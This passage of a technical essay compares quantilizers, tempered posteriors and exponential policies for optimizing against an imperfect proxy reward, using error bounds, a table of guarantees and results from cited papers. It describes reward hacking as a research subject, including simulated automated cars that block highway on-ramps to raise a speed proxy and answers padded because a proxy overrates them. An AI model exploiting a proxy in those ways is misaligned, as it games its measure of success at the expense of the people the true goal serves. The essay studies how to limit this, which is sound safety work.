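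Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replied that the designers can define the desired reward function as the output of a specified process for interpreting human preferences. That function is then among the hypotheses by definition, provided the designers include enough hypotheses. Armstrong also argued that the sacrifice in the example depends on the shape of the functions. If the first plan scored −5 on the true function instead of 0, its average would be −0.8 and the maximizer would choose the second plan. Demski agreed that such assumptions could help but wasn't sure they would be enough.

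There is also a mathematical reply. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the loss from using a slightly wrong prior. The bound covers Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the posterior and takes the best action under it. Over H rounds, the wrong prior costs at most

2 × H² × (distance between the priors) × (range of the average rewards)

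The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. With one round, a distance of 0.01 and a range of 1, the loss is at most 0.02. A nearly right prior is therefore safe enough when little is at stake. But the bound grows with the range of the rewards, so it is weak when rare disasters are possible. The distance also covers all the actions jointly, so a belief that is wrong about only ten actions in a thousand can still be far from the right one.

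### Setting the strength by a measured error

Demski finds it attractive that greater certainty about the goal allows a quantilizer to optimize harder. This intuition can become an explicit rule. Suppose developers know that the average absolute error of the proxy is at most k over the reference policy's answers. They can get such a limit from labelled answers that they did not use to fit the proxy, and statisticians call it a generalization bound. If a policy makes no answer more than M times as likely as before, it can multiply the average error by at most M, so

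average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − M × k

Taylor's earlier result shows that, for a given M, the quantilizer with q = 1/M has the highest average proxy reward. The developers can then choose the q that gives the best guarantee. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee 1 − q/2 − k/q is highest at q = √(2k). For the exponential policy, the average score is about 1 − 1/β and M is about β, so the best β is about 1/√k.

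| Average error at most | Best q | Guaranteed true reward | Best β | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.72 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.86 |
| 0.00125 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 28 | 0.93 |

This is a valid argument for lowering β when the proxy gets worse, and it needs no premise about tempering. It assumes that the proxy's errors may be wherever the policy puts the most weight. That assumption is pessimistic, but less so than it sounds, because a strong optimizer selects for answers that the proxy overrates. The argument also favours the quantilizer over the exponential policy in every row.

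Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a related result for the win rate, which is how often a policy's answer beats one from the reference policy. They measure the proxy's error as the share of reference-answer pairs that it ranks differently from the true reward. For a quantilizer with q = 1/M, the shortfall against any comparison policy has two main terms. One is at most a constant multiple of M times the proxy's error, and the other measures how much of the comparison policy's probability exceeds M times the reference policy's. No method that uses only reference samples and their proxy scores can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-n nearly matches it with a well-chosen n but gets worse if n is too large, while the quantilizer can safely use any number of samples once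 M is set.

The best policy depends on the measure of success. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) targets a high average reward and weights each answer by a linear function of its score, cut off at zero, as the chi-squared penalty does. Sriraman and Block show that this method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. But win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one as equal losses. Neither approach leads to the exponential policy, so these guarantees support soft optimization in general more than they support a lower β.

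They are also harder to use for an agent that acts over time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that see false rewards in some situations, and proves that quantilizing limits the damage, though the limit can be weak when the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding situations.

### Actions on which nobody checked the proxy

Most of the theory of tempering assumes that the data come from the same source whatever η the analyst picks. Changing β, however, affects which answers people receive and therefore which errors in the proxy matter.

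*Correlated Proxies* includes a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized the proxy, the automated cars stopped on the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved quickly while the cars stuck behind the automated ones waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so more data on ordinary driving would not have exposed the flaw in the proxy. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.3 for the original driving policy and −57.4 after optimization without a penalty. With the best penalty it was −1.15, fairly close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward.

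The paper's bound on true reward also determines how strong the penalty should be. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9 under the original policy, the penalty is the square root of the chi-squared divergence times 0.44 standard deviations of the proxy. With a correlation of 0.99, the multiplier falls to 0.14 standard deviations. In the experiments, however, the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best.

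Distance from the reference policy indicates only how large the proxy's errors could be. Wahi formalizes this by assuming a limit on the error that rises with distance. Under that assumption, keeping the policy closer to the reference lowers the worst possible overestimate, but a policy can move far away and still avoid the places where the proxy is wrong. The analogy with tempering therefore fails because the data come from different sources, though this difference also gives developers a separate reason for caution.

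### Spread that the policy acts out

Widening a posterior can correct overconfidence, but making a policy more random has a downside unless the answers it adds are good ones. A developer can still avoid padding when a posterior gives a 10% probability to a padded answer being the best one, whereas a policy that gives padded answers a 10% probability pads one answer in ten. Statisticians usually average over a posterior's spread when they make a prediction, but users see individual answers sampled from the policy.

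The SafeBayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen also scores randomly drawn candidates, but only to choose η. The analyst can still use the posterior average for the final prediction.

Thompson sampling is a better counterexample, because it acts on random draws from the posterior and benefits from doing so. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must learn d unknown coefficients while maximizing its reward. Earlier proofs of good performance required a posterior wider than Bayes' rule prescribes. The paper shows that this widening amounts to tempering, with η proportional to 1/d. If η is exactly 1/d, an agent with 25 coefficients uses a posterior about five times as wide as the standard one. The extra width maintains the chance that the agent draws an optimistic hypothesis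 and tries an action it would otherwise neglect. Without it, the paper's bound on the total loss grows exponentially with d.

In this case a lower η helps even though the model is right, because the agent explores more, observes the true reward of each action and learns from it. Exploration also adds to the loss. With η proportional to 1/d, the unavoidable loss grows as d^(3/2), while the lower limit for all methods grows only as d. A language model that gets no feedback on how good its answers were loses reward to the randomness without learning from it.

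Demski notes that randomness can also help against an adversary, because an opponent cannot fully exploit a choice it cannot predict. The guarantee based on M × k treats the proxy's errors as if an adversary had placed them, which is why it favours a spread-out policy. Someone who thinks the errors are random has much less reason to prefer such a policy.

### The missing SafeBayes for rewards

SafeBayes tests each η on the next observation, which is the kind of outcome the model is meant to predict. A proxy reward is used because true outcomes are scarce, and checking the proxy takes many of them. If errors cannot exceed 1, showing with 95% confidence that the average error is at most 0.005 takes about 600 labelled answers, even if the proxy is exactly right about all of them. Showing that it is at most 0.00125 takes about 2,400. Statisticians who hold out data to choose η, as Lee and colleagues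 do, face a milder version of this problem, because their held-out data are usually no harder to get than the rest.

No published work appears to use SafeBayes, or a sequential rule modelled on it, to set β for a proxy reward. One reason may be that sequential scoring would serve little purpose there. SafeBayes adds up its scores over time to detect a posterior that keeps shifting between bad candidates, but with a fixed proxy and reference policy, the policy for each β does not change as labels arrive. The rule would reduce to choosing the β with the highest average true reward on the labelled answers, which is essentially what HedgeTune does. A sequential version would make more sense if the developers kept retraining the reward model on new labels.

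The nearest relative comes from Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. The method fits a model to the measurements so far, measures wherever the model looks promising, and fits the model again. This tends to concentrate the measurements near the current best point, and the model can become overconfident exactly there. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, lower η when past prediction errors are larger than the model expected. They adapt the information-matching rule described earlier:

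η² = (average predicted variance + noise variance) / (average predicted variance + average squared error)

with η never above one. If the predicted variance is 0.5, the noise variance 0.5 and the squared error 3.5, η is 0.5. As the predictions improve, η returns towards one.

Li and Luo compared this rule with the standard η = 1 on 61 test problems. Tempering came closer to the highest point on 39 problems and the standard update on 17 when the noise was normally distributed and the next measurement was chosen by a common method. Across twelve combinations of noise and selection method, tempering won more often in nine and tied in one. The results were mixed under heavy-tailed noise. Li and Luo also warn against very small exponents on theoretical grounds, because the model then learns too little from its measurements.

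This is good evidence that tempering can help an optimizer whose own choices determine its data. But each measurement in these tests is a noisy reading of the function the optimizer is meant to maximize. If proxy scores replaced those readings, the rule would compare the model's predictions with more proxy scores. It would lower η if the model predicted those scores badly, but it would not detect that the proxy consistently overrated padding.
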